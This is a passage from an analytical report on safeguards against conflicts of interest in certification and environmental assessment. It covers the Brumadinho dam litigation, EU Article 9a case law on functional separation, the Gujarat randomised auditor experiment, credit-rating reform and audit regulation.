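
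A lawyer for the victims' families says other engineers had refused to certify the dam before TÜV SÜD did, according to taz's *Dammbruch im brasilianischen Brumadinho*. If so, Vale could look for an assessor who would certify it. The refusals would also suggest that a competent engineer could have seen the danger.

TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. It says that qualified engineers in Brazil issued a legitimate declaration, that the dam was stable at the time, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. It also says nobody has conclusively shown that the certificate caused the collapse. A panel of engineers commissioned by Vale's lawyers found that the dam failed without visible warning signs, but also that it had been only marginally stable, which a calculation of the stability factor should reveal.

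Refusing a certificate would not have strengthened the dam, but the claimants argue that it would have led to evacuations, restrictions on operations and warnings to the public. Their argument seems plausible for at least some of the victims, since Vale's canteen stood in the path of the mud and, according to the families' lawyer, those responsible knew this.

No court has yet decided whether TÜV SÜD is liable or whether anyone committed a crime. In Brazil, preliminary hearings began in February 2026 and will continue until May 2027, after which a judge may send the case to a jury, according to Agência Brasil (2026). The 15 accused were 11 former Vale directors, managers and engineers and four TÜV SÜD employees. In April, a higher court restored the charges against Vale's former chief executive, bringing the number of accused to 16, according to *Brazil court reinstates charges against former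 Vale CEO*.

In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. The court began hearing the company's engineers on 2 December 2026, and a ruling is unlikely before 2027. Munich's public prosecutor expects to finish a separate criminal investigation by early 2027. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.5 billion reais (about €6 billion) in compensation, but this does not settle TÜV SÜD's liability as the certifier.

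Brazil responded by banning dams of this type, which companies build up in stages on top of the waste, and by raising the penalties for breaking dam safety rules. The ban removes some of the most dangerous dams, and that may well matter more than any change to the certifiers' incentives. But mining companies still choose and hire the outside engineers who certify the remaining dams.

### The case for delegation

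Regulators have good reasons to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. Designers usually know a flight control system better than any official, and governments struggle to hire enough specialists. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also saves manufacturers from waiting for an official to review routine changes. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* quotes the FAA as saying that its processes have "consistently produced safe aircraft designs". The safety record offers some support for this claim. No passenger died in an accident on a large US airline between February 2009 and April 2018, and those airlines flew many aircraft that company employees had helped to certify.

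The argument from expertise is reasonably consistent with these disasters, but it does not justify leaving the verdict to the experts. An authorised representative at Boeing noticed a problem with MCAS, and if the prosecutors are right, TÜV SÜD's engineers knew that the dam was unstable. The regulators did not benefit from this knowledge. Expertise inside a company is useful to a regulator only if the experts can report adverse findings to the regulator and have good reason to do so.

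The shortage of staff is also real, but it makes supervision difficult too. MMS left many critical drilling decisions to the industry, partly because it lacked resources and technical expertise, although it did not have company employees acting in its name as the FAA did. If the FAA had reviewed every MAX plan itself with too few engineers, it might still have missed MCAS. A regulator that delegates still needs enough people of its own to recognise which changes matter, and in 2016 key FAA engineers did not know that MCAS had become four times as powerful.

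Speed is harder to defend in the case of the 737 MAX, because Boeing was rushing to catch up with Airbus. The company had a strong financial interest in a safe aircraft, and the grounding cost it about $20 billion. But those losses came years after the decisions about MCAS, while the pressure to deliver the aircraft on time was immediate.

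## Does separating functions inside government secure an independent decision?

The United States and Japan split up agencies that had both promoted and regulated an industry. EU law requires less of a public body that has to approve a project it wants to build. The body may keep both roles if it uses functional separation, which means giving conflicting tasks to units within the body that have their own staff, resources and autonomy.

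### Article 9a of the EIA directive

The EU added Article 9a to its EIA directive in 2014. It requires member states to ensure that every approving authority carries out its duties under the directive objectively and is not in a situation that gives rise to a conflict of interest. When the authority is also the project developer, member states must at least provide "an appropriate separation between conflicting functions".

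The first of these paragraphs reads like a ban on conflicts of interest, but the second allows one of the most serious conflicts if different people do the work. The directive doesn't define an appropriate separation, and for a decade the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had no case on the question.

Some governments required little separation in the meantime. The Dutch rules required it among the officials who prepare a decision but not among the politicians who take it, according to Drahmann (2024) in *Is het 'no conflict of interest'-principe correct geïmplementeerd in de Nederlandse mer-regelgeving?* Typically, a municipality's infrastructure department acts as the developer and its permits department reviews the study. The government sent parliament draft guidance in 2017, but seven years later Drahmann could find no final version. Spain's law mostly repeats the directive's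 wording, which García Ureta (2025) considers insufficient in *Separación de funciones en evaluaciones de impacto ambiental*.

### Seaport and "real autonomy"

The Court of Justice had already developed a test in a case about plans. A separate 2001 EU directive requires public bodies to assess the environmental effects of certain plans and programmes, and to consult environmental authorities about them. In Northern Ireland, the Department of the Environment drew up land-use plans and was also the authority to consult, so it would have consulted itself. A company called Seaport, a district council and others challenged this.

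In 2011 the Court ruled that the directive did not require a second authority. IEMA's *ECJ rules in Northern Ireland's favour on land-use plan* reported that a unit inside the department was enough if it had real autonomy, in particular its own administrative and human resources. According to a commentary published by InforMEA, the High Court in Northern Ireland and the Court's own adviser, Advocate General Bot, had wanted more. They thought the directive aimed at a transparent and credible consultation, whereas the Court wanted an objective opinion and did not think this necessarily required independence from the body making the plan. In the auditors' terms, the Court was roughly asking for independence in fact and was less concerned with the appearance of it.

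### The Ghent laundry

Sogent, a public body set up by the Belgian city of Ghent, wanted to redevelop a laundry site. It applied to the city's executive for a permit, with a note on the likely environmental effects. Under Flemish law, the city's environmental officer had to screen applications from the city itself. The law required the officer to work independently and neutrally, and prohibited penalizing the officer for doing so. On 1 September 2020 the officer found that the project would probably have no significant effects, so it did not need an impact study. The executive granted the permit in December.

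The province of East Flanders rejected an appeal by two owners of a neighbouring building. They then went to the Council for Permit Disputes, a Flemish administrative court. In October 2022 the court annulled the province's decision and refused the permit.

Flanders already sent a municipality's own projects to the province if they needed a full assessment, but projects that needed only screening stayed with the municipality. The officer's finding therefore affected both whether there would be an impact study and whether the city kept control of the decision. Ireland has a similar arrangement, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EIA conflicts of interest flagged in CJEU ruling* (2025). A local authority screens its own development and must apply to the national planning board only if the project needs an assessment.

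The Council for Permit Disputes did not think the officer had real autonomy. The officer worked for the city and had no separate staff or resources, and another law required municipal employees to work loyally and actively towards the municipality's goals. Schelstraete, a critic whom Drahmann cites, replied that a general duty of loyalty can't oblige an official to ignore a specific duty of independence. He also noted that the city council appointed the officer, while the executive was behind the project. His reply seems reasonable as a point of law, but it leaves open whether an officer who delayed the city's own project would be treated worse at work in the years that followed.

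The province and Sogent appealed to Belgium's Council of State, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 9a applied to screening at all. The Court ruled on 8 May 2025, in case C-236/24, that it did. According to the judgment, reprinted in Danish in the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2025.7* (2025), Article 9a covers the duties arising from the directive, and screening is one of them. The Court added that an authority relies on the developer's information in both screening and a full assessment, so it needs to be objective at both stages. A biased screening could also defeat the directive's main purpose, which is to have projects with significant effects assessed before anyone approves them.

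The province and Sogent had also relied on a 2013 amendment proposed in the European Parliament, which mentioned conflicts of interest only for projects undergoing a full assessment. The Court answered that the final text was different and that nothing in the directive limited Article 9a to such projects.

For the required separation, the Court applied the real autonomy test from Seaport to the unit that screens the authority's own projects.

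The Court's reasoning on screening is persuasive. If an authority wrongly clears its own project at this stage, outsiders have no impact study to check, as happened with the Guyanese power plant. But the Court did not say whether Ghent's officer passed the test, because the Council of State had not asked. It also left the Council of State to check whether the laundry project was of a type the directive covers.

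Lawyers still disagree about how strict the test is. In a later case, the Flemish Government argued that the words "in particular" made separate staff and money only one factor among several, and that many municipalities have just one environmental officer, so a rule requiring separate staff would not fit how they work. García Ureta reads the test much more strictly. He thinks the unit must have its own resources, its staff must be protected from removal, and two units under the same minister fail the test unless the law makes their separation real. The Court's sentence fits his reading on resources better than the government's. But the Court also accepted a unit inside the authority, so a common superior can't by itself make an arrangement unlawful.

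The effects may reach well beyond Belgium. Danish law already applied the separation to screening, but the commentary from the University of Copenhagen expresses doubt that Danish municipalities always keep staff and money separate enough when they assess their own road and watercourse projects.

### Flanders moves the decision

In April 2024, before the Court of Justice ruled, the Flemish parliament tried to save the old system. It amended the law to say that the officer's duty to support the municipality's goals did not affect the officer's independence. It also confirmed that projects needing only screening would stay with the municipality.

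A local campaign group and five individuals challenged the change. They argued that the officer was usually a member of the municipality's own staff (Grondwettelijk Hof, *Arrest nr. 122/2025*, 2025). If no officer was available, the municipal secretary could temporarily do the job. On 18 September 2025 the Grondwettelijk Hof, Belgium's constitutional court, annulled the provision that kept these projects with the municipality because it found too few guarantees of the officers' objectivity. The amendment had described the officers as independent without giving them any staff or money.

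*Screeningsplicht bij vergunningen voor eigen aanvragen* (2025), from the association of Flemish municipalities (VVSG), describes the practical trouble the ruling caused. The region's environment department told municipalities to send their own applications to the province. But the law still named the municipality as the approving authority, so a permit from the province might be open to challenge too. Existing permits stayed in force, though with less legal certainty.

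VVSG considered three solutions. One was to give each environmental officer a separate staff and budget, but the association could not see how this would work. Another was to send the whole decision to the province, which would remove the impression that municipalities were judging themselves but might cause delays and leave the decision to people who knew less about the area. The third was to let a Flemish expert centre do the screening while the municipality kept the final decision. Ghent had already tried something similar after the 2022 ruling. According to Stad Gent, the city administration, the provincial officer screened the city's projects and could return the file to the city for the permit decision.

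Flanders transfers the whole decision to a higher authority. Under a decree of 21 November 2025, now in force, the province decides on municipal projects that need screening or a full assessment, and the Flemish Government decides on the provinces' projects, according to *Environmental law* by the law firm Eubelius. No regional authority ranks above the Flemish Government, so its own projects need some other safeguard.

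Flanders moved in the opposite direction on land-use plans. Since 1 December 2025, the team preparing a plan has decided whether it needs an assessment, a decision previously made by the expert centre, according to VVSG's *Project-MER en project-m.e.r.-screening bij omgevingsvergunning (inclusief tools) voor lokale overheden*. The team must still consult the centre. The Flemish environment minister defended treating plans differently from permit applications by saying that plans serve a broader public interest and that no court had found a problem with them. That defence seems weak because Seaport concerned plans, although it dealt with consultation and not screening, and García Ureta thinks the reasoning in the Ghent case also applies to plans.

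### Does Article 9a reach a shareholder?

Sogent was legally separate from Ghent, so the Council for Permit Disputes first had to decide whether the city was really the developer. The city council appointed Sogent's board, and the board's chair also sat on the city's executive. Sogent carried out projects on the city's behalf with the city's money or guarantees. The Council for Permit Disputes concluded that Sogent had no funds or decision-making power of its own, and that the project belonged to Ghent. The Council of State did not refer this point to the Court of Justice, so the Court did not rule on it.

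The position of the regional government that owns 30% of Arle Hydro is much less clear. Drahmann expects a Dutch court to treat a company with its own legal personality and board as the developer, even if a municipality owned shares in it. But she points out that courts interpret EU law according to its purpose. She adds that a conflict can exist despite the separate company if municipal officials do the company's work, or if a politician sits on its board and also decides on its permit. She thinks a partnership with other developers is more likely to keep a suitable distance from the municipality than a company the municipality wholly owns.

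According to VVSG, the memorandum accompanying the 2025 Flemish decree says that an authority may count as a co-applicant even if it did not submit the application, depending on the facts of each case. Its examples include an authority that provides more than 50% of the applicant's funding, holds more than 50% of the decision-making power, or has a property right in the project.

A 30% shareholding fits neither of the first two examples, although the region might fit the last one if it also owned the valley. The list is not exhaustive, but a 50% threshold would be a poor guide to when money affects a decision, because in the earlier example of a harmful project, a holding above 12.5% was enough to turn a refusal into an approval.

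Article 9a's first paragraph could also cover a region with a large financial stake, because it prohibits conflicts of interest without mentioning developers. Applied literally, though, it would have the odd result that a minority shareholder would have to give up the decision while an authority building the whole project could keep it by separating its staff. A court would probably avoid this by letting the shareholder separate its functions too. The preamble to the 2014 amendment supports that solution, because it describes functional separation as one way to prevent conflicts. How large a stake would trigger the duty remains unsettled.

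### Four designs under pressure

An autonomous unit stops a project's promoters from also judging it, but it works less well if the unit and the promoters answer to the same politician. In Ghent, the executive granted the permit after the officer's screening, so the city would have made the final decision even if the officer had been fully autonomous. Drahmann would put different members of the municipal executive in charge of the project and the permit. This would give each role its own advocate, but both politicians would still belong to the same executive. The Dutch government considered a general legal duty of impartiality sufficient, because people could go to court if an authority breached it.

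The unit's funding can also compromise its independence. The Court of Justice requires the unit to have its own resources but does not say who should set its budget. If the council that wants a new road also sets the unit's yearly budget, it has much the same hold over the unit as Arle Hydro has over a consultancy hoping for another contract. A budget fixed for several years would help. However, a municipality with a single environmental officer may have no real unit to protect.

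When officials with a private interest in a project recuse themselves, the public body still has its own stake in the project, and its budget and political leaders stay the same. Recusal can also leave too few people to decide, as when the chairman of Western Australia's environmental regulator completed the Browse assessment alone.

Suppose a five-member board needs three members for a valid decision. If each has a 30% chance of a conflict on a given project, independently of the others, the board will have too few eligible members about 16% of the time. If the conflicts always occur together, because all five work for the same ministry, the figure rises to 30%. A board therefore needs substitutes who don't share the source of the conflict. The old Flemish rule provided a poor substitute, since the municipal secretary who could stand in for the officer was also a municipal official.

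Transferring the decision removes the developer's direct control over it. It also helps with the budget and the shortage of members, provided the new authority has its own staff and isn't helping to pay for the project. But the new authority may want the same outcome as the developer. East Flanders could have corrected Ghent's decision in 2021, but it rejected the neighbours' appeal and then joined Sogent in appealing to the Council of State. The province may have sincerely thought that the law allowed the arrangement, so this isn't evidence of bias, but it shows that a second authority won't necessarily reach a different answer. A transfer can also give the review to an authority with a stake in the project, as at Bakun, where Malaysia moved it from the federal government to a state that was going to own part of the dam.

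Dutch regional environmental services are a middle option between an autonomous unit and a full transfer. They have their own staff and advise several municipalities, so one municipality's project should matter less to them. Drahmann suggests having them review the environmental effects whenever a municipality is the developer. However, they can generally only advise, so the municipality could still ignore them.

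A review body outside the authority that wants the project can check a study. During the Dutch debate on Article 9a, members of parliament asked whether compulsory review by the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment could serve as the required separation. The government said no, because the commission reviews a completed report, whereas the separation has to last throughout the preparation of the decision. This is a good reason not to rely on the commission alone, but an outside review could still reveal mistakes that the authority's own staff had missed or preferred not to mention.

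The timing also means that a project cleared at screening never reaches the commission. Drahmann suggests also considering compulsory review of screening decisions. This could be especially useful for national projects, because no higher domestic authority can take over the decision. However, a government that wanted the project would still make the final decision, and the reviewing body would need a secure budget and enough members without conflicts of interest.

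| Design | Common political superior | Shared budget | Too few unconflicted members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous unit | Still there, unless the unit also takes the final decision free from instructions | A risk if the body promoting the project sets the unit's budget | A serious problem where one official does all the work |
| Recusal | Still there | Still there | Can leave nobody able to decide |
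| Transfer to another authority | Usually avoided for local projects, but harder for those of the highest authority | Avoided if the new authority does not fund the project or share its revenue | Avoided if the new authority has enough staff |
| Independent review body | Still there for the final decision | Still there for the final decision; the reviewers need separate funding | Outside experts can review the study, but do not replace the people who decide |

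If a region owns 30% of Arle Hydro, moving both the screening and the consent to an authority without a stake would remove more of the conflict of interest than rearranging the region's own staff in any way. An independent review would also help, since the new authority might want the electricity too. EU law does not clearly require either the transfer or the review.

The court cases can't show whether any of these designs changes how many harmful projects are approved. VVSG says that when municipalities screened their own projects, they usually found that no full assessment was necessary. This could be because they were lenient or because most municipal projects are small.

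The Flemish transfer might help separate these explanations, as S&P's change of payment did for bond ratings. Researchers could check whether the provinces require full assessments of municipal projects more often than municipalities did for comparable projects. They would have to account for the new assessment rules that Flanders introduced on 1 December 2025, days after the decree. Private projects that municipalities still screen would make a reasonable comparison group, because the new rules apply to them but the transfer does not.

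## Does it help to change who chooses, pays and checks the assessor?

Moving a decision from a municipality to a province changes who reads an environmental study, but the developer usually still chooses and pays the people who write it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, that changed who chose pollution auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

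### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court order has required many of Gujarat's most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the old system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The factories in the experiment used private firms, whose staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure air and water pollution.

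The old system already had several common safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, auditors, factories and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

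The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
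- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, which means that they repeated the measurements to test whether the auditor had reported truthfully. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

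Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-checks. If the plants had been aiming to comply narrowly, the back-checks would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

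The new system reduced these false reports by about 80% but did not eliminate them. Under it, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new one. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved and did not simply replace them with more honest ones.

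An auditor who skips a measurement and writes down a figure just under the limit knows that the figure is invented. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that such a reform can reduce deliberate leniency, but weaker evidence that it would correct a consultant who sincerely underestimates the harm to a river.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, says that air and water emissions fell by 28%. The article does not report that figure, and its result for air pollution gives the figure little support.

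The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up. The estimated average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline statistically significant.

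Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to show that polluters should not choose their own auditors, and called the old system a disingenuous baseline. The baseline was certainly weak, and a reform might achieve less where auditors already take real measurements. But many assessors around the world, including most EIA consultancies, still work for the companies they assess, so the comparison is relevant well beyond Gujarat.

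### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment compared plants under the whole package with plants under none of it, so it measured only the combined effect of the changes. Random assignment might have accounted for most of the improvement, or it might have achieved little without the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues considered their sample too small to test the parts separately. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant 16 groups of about 30 plants each.

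The pollution reported by auditors under the new system rose sharply at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Auditors under the old system reported no such rise. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed then. Audit firms that had recently been through a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. Higher income alone is unlikely to explain the more accurate reporting, since the same firms behaved differently at different plants.

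The parts probably also depend on one another. Without checks, a better-paid auditor could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If auditors faced checks but factories still chose them, a reputation for leniency would bring in work. And an auditor whom the regulator assigns but underpays cannot afford to take the samples.

In the earlier inequality, random assignment lowers the cost of honesty, because the client can no longer take its business elsewhere. Back-checks raise the chance of detection by more than a 20% rate might suggest. If an auditor invents the readings on ten visits, and each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them is checked.

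### What Gujarat did with the results

The regulator's leadership approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the court's approval, which came only in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the state would assign auditors at random and double-check their work. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee.

The regulator did not adopt the independent back-checks. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves in 2019 and had not sent anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been to blame. It had helped pay for the experiment and was describing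 the experiment's influence on policy, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this failure.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues* describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the reports calculated total air pollution, five of them incorrectly. The reports were not public, and the state had abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018, which probably made it harder for the regulator to check them. The findings show that random assignment did not guarantee a competent audit. They don't show that the reform stopped working, because many of these plants were power stations, refineries and other large sites, unlike the smaller factories in the experiment.

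Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme but did not adopt it. India introduced national rules for environmental audits in August 2025. These also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an unofficial summary, says the government will set the fees and the method of assignment in later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in how they divide authority. If the guidelines leave out independent back-checks, India will have adopted a version of the reform that the experiment did not test.

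### A public board for credit raters

The United States came close to a similar reform for bond ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued complex mortgage bonds had chosen and paid the agencies that rated the bonds, and many highly rated bonds had collapsed. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the agencies required issuers to pay upfront. This made it harder for an issuer to pay only the agency that offered the best rating, but the issuer still chose the agency.

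In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped issuers from choosing the agency that gave each new complex bond its first rating. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with investors in the majority, would have assigned the agency instead, and could have given more work to agencies with better records. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice.

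Negotiators from the two houses of Congress replaced the board with a requirement that the SEC study the idea, and let the SEC decide whether a rule was necessary. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but it never created the board. The rating agencies had opposed the plan. Critics argued that investors might treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement, that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that the board could have its own conflicts of interest.

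The argument about competition seems weak if agencies compete to please issuers, since car inspectors became more lenient when they had more competitors. It would be stronger if the board assigned work regardless of quality. But rewarding accuracy is harder for bonds than for factory pollution. A college can repeat a pollution reading within days, while a bond may take years to default, and even a good rating will sometimes precede a default. An EIA has the same problem when it forecasts how a river will change over decades. Back-checks could still test its survey data and the calculations behind the forecast.

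### Disclosure

Telling readers about a conflict of interest is much easier than removing it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure. Disclosure works only if readers can estimate how far the conflict has biased the advice and then correct for it. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, adds the condition that disclosure must not make the advice itself worse.

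Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more if they guessed its value accurately. Advisers, who had a closer look, suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the incentive for high guesses.

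Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more. Disclosure can therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect. As an invented example, suppose a jar is worth $10 and an adviser with a hidden conflict suggests $12. The estimator takes off $0.50 and guesses $11.50. After disclosure, the adviser suggests $14, and the estimator takes off $1.50 and guesses $12.50, which is further from the true value despite the larger discount.

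Cain and his co-authors give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Some advisers inflate their figures because they expect readers to discount them, while others feel morally freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Readers also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen, even when they know it is unreliable. Cain adds that a reader who knows what an adviser wants may feel pressure to go along with it.

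Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. The criticism is fair, but a student advising a stranger about a jar of coins also differs greatly from a licensed engineer. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but their advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In their experiment, though, the clients were the people who needed accurate information. An EIA consultancy competes for the developer's business, so competition could have the opposite effect.

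An approving authority already knows that Arle Hydro pays its consultancy, so disclosing this would add little. Disclosure is more useful when it reveals something unexpected, such as a consultant's shares in the company, and when the authority can respond by rejecting the consultant or ordering a second study. A second study could also help readers correct for bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice.

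### Rotation, cooling-off periods and limits on consulting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, left companies to choose and pay their auditors but moved the choice from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also banned audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. Firms can still sell these companies tax advice with the committee's approval, and can sell consulting to companies they don't audit.

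The consulting ban gives auditors less to gain from keeping a client happy, but they could still lose the audit fee. The earlier finding that larger consulting fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might not survive suggests that the ban may not have changed much. Researchers can't easily isolate the ban's effect because the act introduced several other reforms at about the same time.

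Under the act, the partner leading an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. Three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms as well, but Congress did not. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied partner rotation in China and found that auditors corrected clients' draft accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. One explanation is that partners are more careful when someone else is about to read their files, so that rotation acts partly as a back-check. However, the firm keeps the client, so it still has a reason to please that client.

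Rotating firms would limit that incentive too, but it would replace auditors who know the company with others who have to learn about it. The EU has required rotation since 2016 for listed companies, banks and insurers, generally after ten years, although member states can allow longer. Gujarat's old system limited audit firms to three years at the same plant, and auditors still filed false reports. If the client chooses the next assessor, it can replace one lenient firm with another.

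A cooling-off period restricts how soon someone can move from one job to another. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm cannot audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. This makes it harder for auditors to get a senior job there by being lenient, but they may be willing to wait a year, and the rule does not cover most lower positions.

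The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects a selection of each firm's audits. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States and found better audits where the home country allowed these inspections. This suggests that back-checks also help outside Gujarat, although countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways.

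Inspections can also fail if the auditor knows which work the inspectors will choose. The audit firm KPMG hired staff from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over this and a separate case of cheating on training exams. The act's cooling-off rule did not apply to these hires because it covers only moves from auditor to client.

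### Accreditation and institutional separation

In India, EIA consultancies need accreditation from a national board, which checks their experts' qualifications and the quality of their work. The environment ministry announced in 2009 that it would stop accepting studies from unaccredited consultancies. The scheme can exclude incompetent firms, and the threat of losing accreditation should discourage some fraud. But the developer still chooses an accredited firm and pays it. In 2011, a former environment minister still complained that "the person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report", as Duflo and colleagues recall. Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and their false readings show that a qualification does not make an assessor independent.

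China removed a different conflict of interest. Many of its EIA institutes belonged to the environmental agencies that approved the studies, so a developer could hire the agency's own institute in the hope of easier approval. In early 2015 the Communist Party's anti-corruption inspectors criticised these arrangements, and the environment ministry ordered the institutes to separate from the agencies. Institutes directly under the ministry had until the end of 2015, and local ones had until the end of 2016.

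The separation ended the agencies' direct financial interest in the institutes' fees, but informal ties between former colleagues could easily continue. The institutes still depended on developers for work. In 2020 a study for a shipping channel in Shenzhen mentioned Zhanjiang, a different coastal city, 35 times, apparently because its writers had copied from another report. One scandal can't show whether studies have improved overall. China also abolished its licences for EIA institutes in 2018, which makes the effect of the separation even harder to measure.

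The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, sorts them by independence. A type A body has no part in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining the things it inspects. A type B body is a separate unit that inspects only for its own parent organisation, like the New York garages that test their owners' fleets. A type C body may belong to an organisation that designs or supplies the things it inspects, and may also inspect for outside customers, provided it keeps inspection separate from design and supply.

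Buyers and regulators can use these labels to see what kind of organization an inspector belongs to, and a law can require type A for dangerous equipment. But even type A inspectors can depend on a client's fees, since the standard lets the owner of a dam choose and pay them. The standard prohibits paying inspectors according to their results, which removes the crudest incentive, but an inspection body can still want to please the owner to win next year's contract. By itself, the standard offers little protection against an owner who looks for a more lenient inspector.

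### Liability

Fines and lawsuits can make a false report more expensive, provided someone discovers it and can prove fault. When China abolished its EIA licences, it raised the penalties for seriously deficient studies. The institute responsible can now be fined three to five times its fee, and the people who wrote the study can be banned from the work. Under a similar rule, the maximum fine for Arle Hydro's €400,000 consultancy would be €2 million. With a 2% chance of detection, the expected fine would be only €40,000, which could easily be less than the profit from the consultancy's next contract.

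Liability can also take a long time to prove. More than seven years after the Brumadinho dam collapsed, no court had decided whether the firm that certified it was liable. And a forecast in an EIA can be wrong without anyone being negligent, so a consultant who words a report carefully may run little risk of being held liable.

The US financial reform law of 2010 exposed credit rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings quoted in official bond documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. Because the rules required ratings in the documents for some bonds backed by loans, sales of those bonds stalled until the SEC waived the requirement. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that after the law passed, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by becoming more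 pessimistic, without becoming more accurate. An EIA consultant facing heavy penalties might similarly list every conceivable harm and leave the authority to work out which ones matter.

### Comparing the safeguards

The ratings in the table show how strongly the evidence suggests that each safeguard makes assessments more accurate. A weak rating can mean that nobody has tested the safeguard properly.

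| Safeguard | Route blocked | Strength of evidence | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, fixed pooled fees, back-checks and accuracy pay together | Choosing a lenient assessor, rewarding a favourable report and inventing data | Strong for pollution readings in Gujarat; untested for EIA forecasts | Fees that cover the work, unannounced checks and a regulator that acts on bad results |
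| Assignment and fixed fees without back-checks | Choosing or rewarding a lenient assessor | Weak; Gujarat's version has had no similar trial | Competent assessors and some other check on their work |
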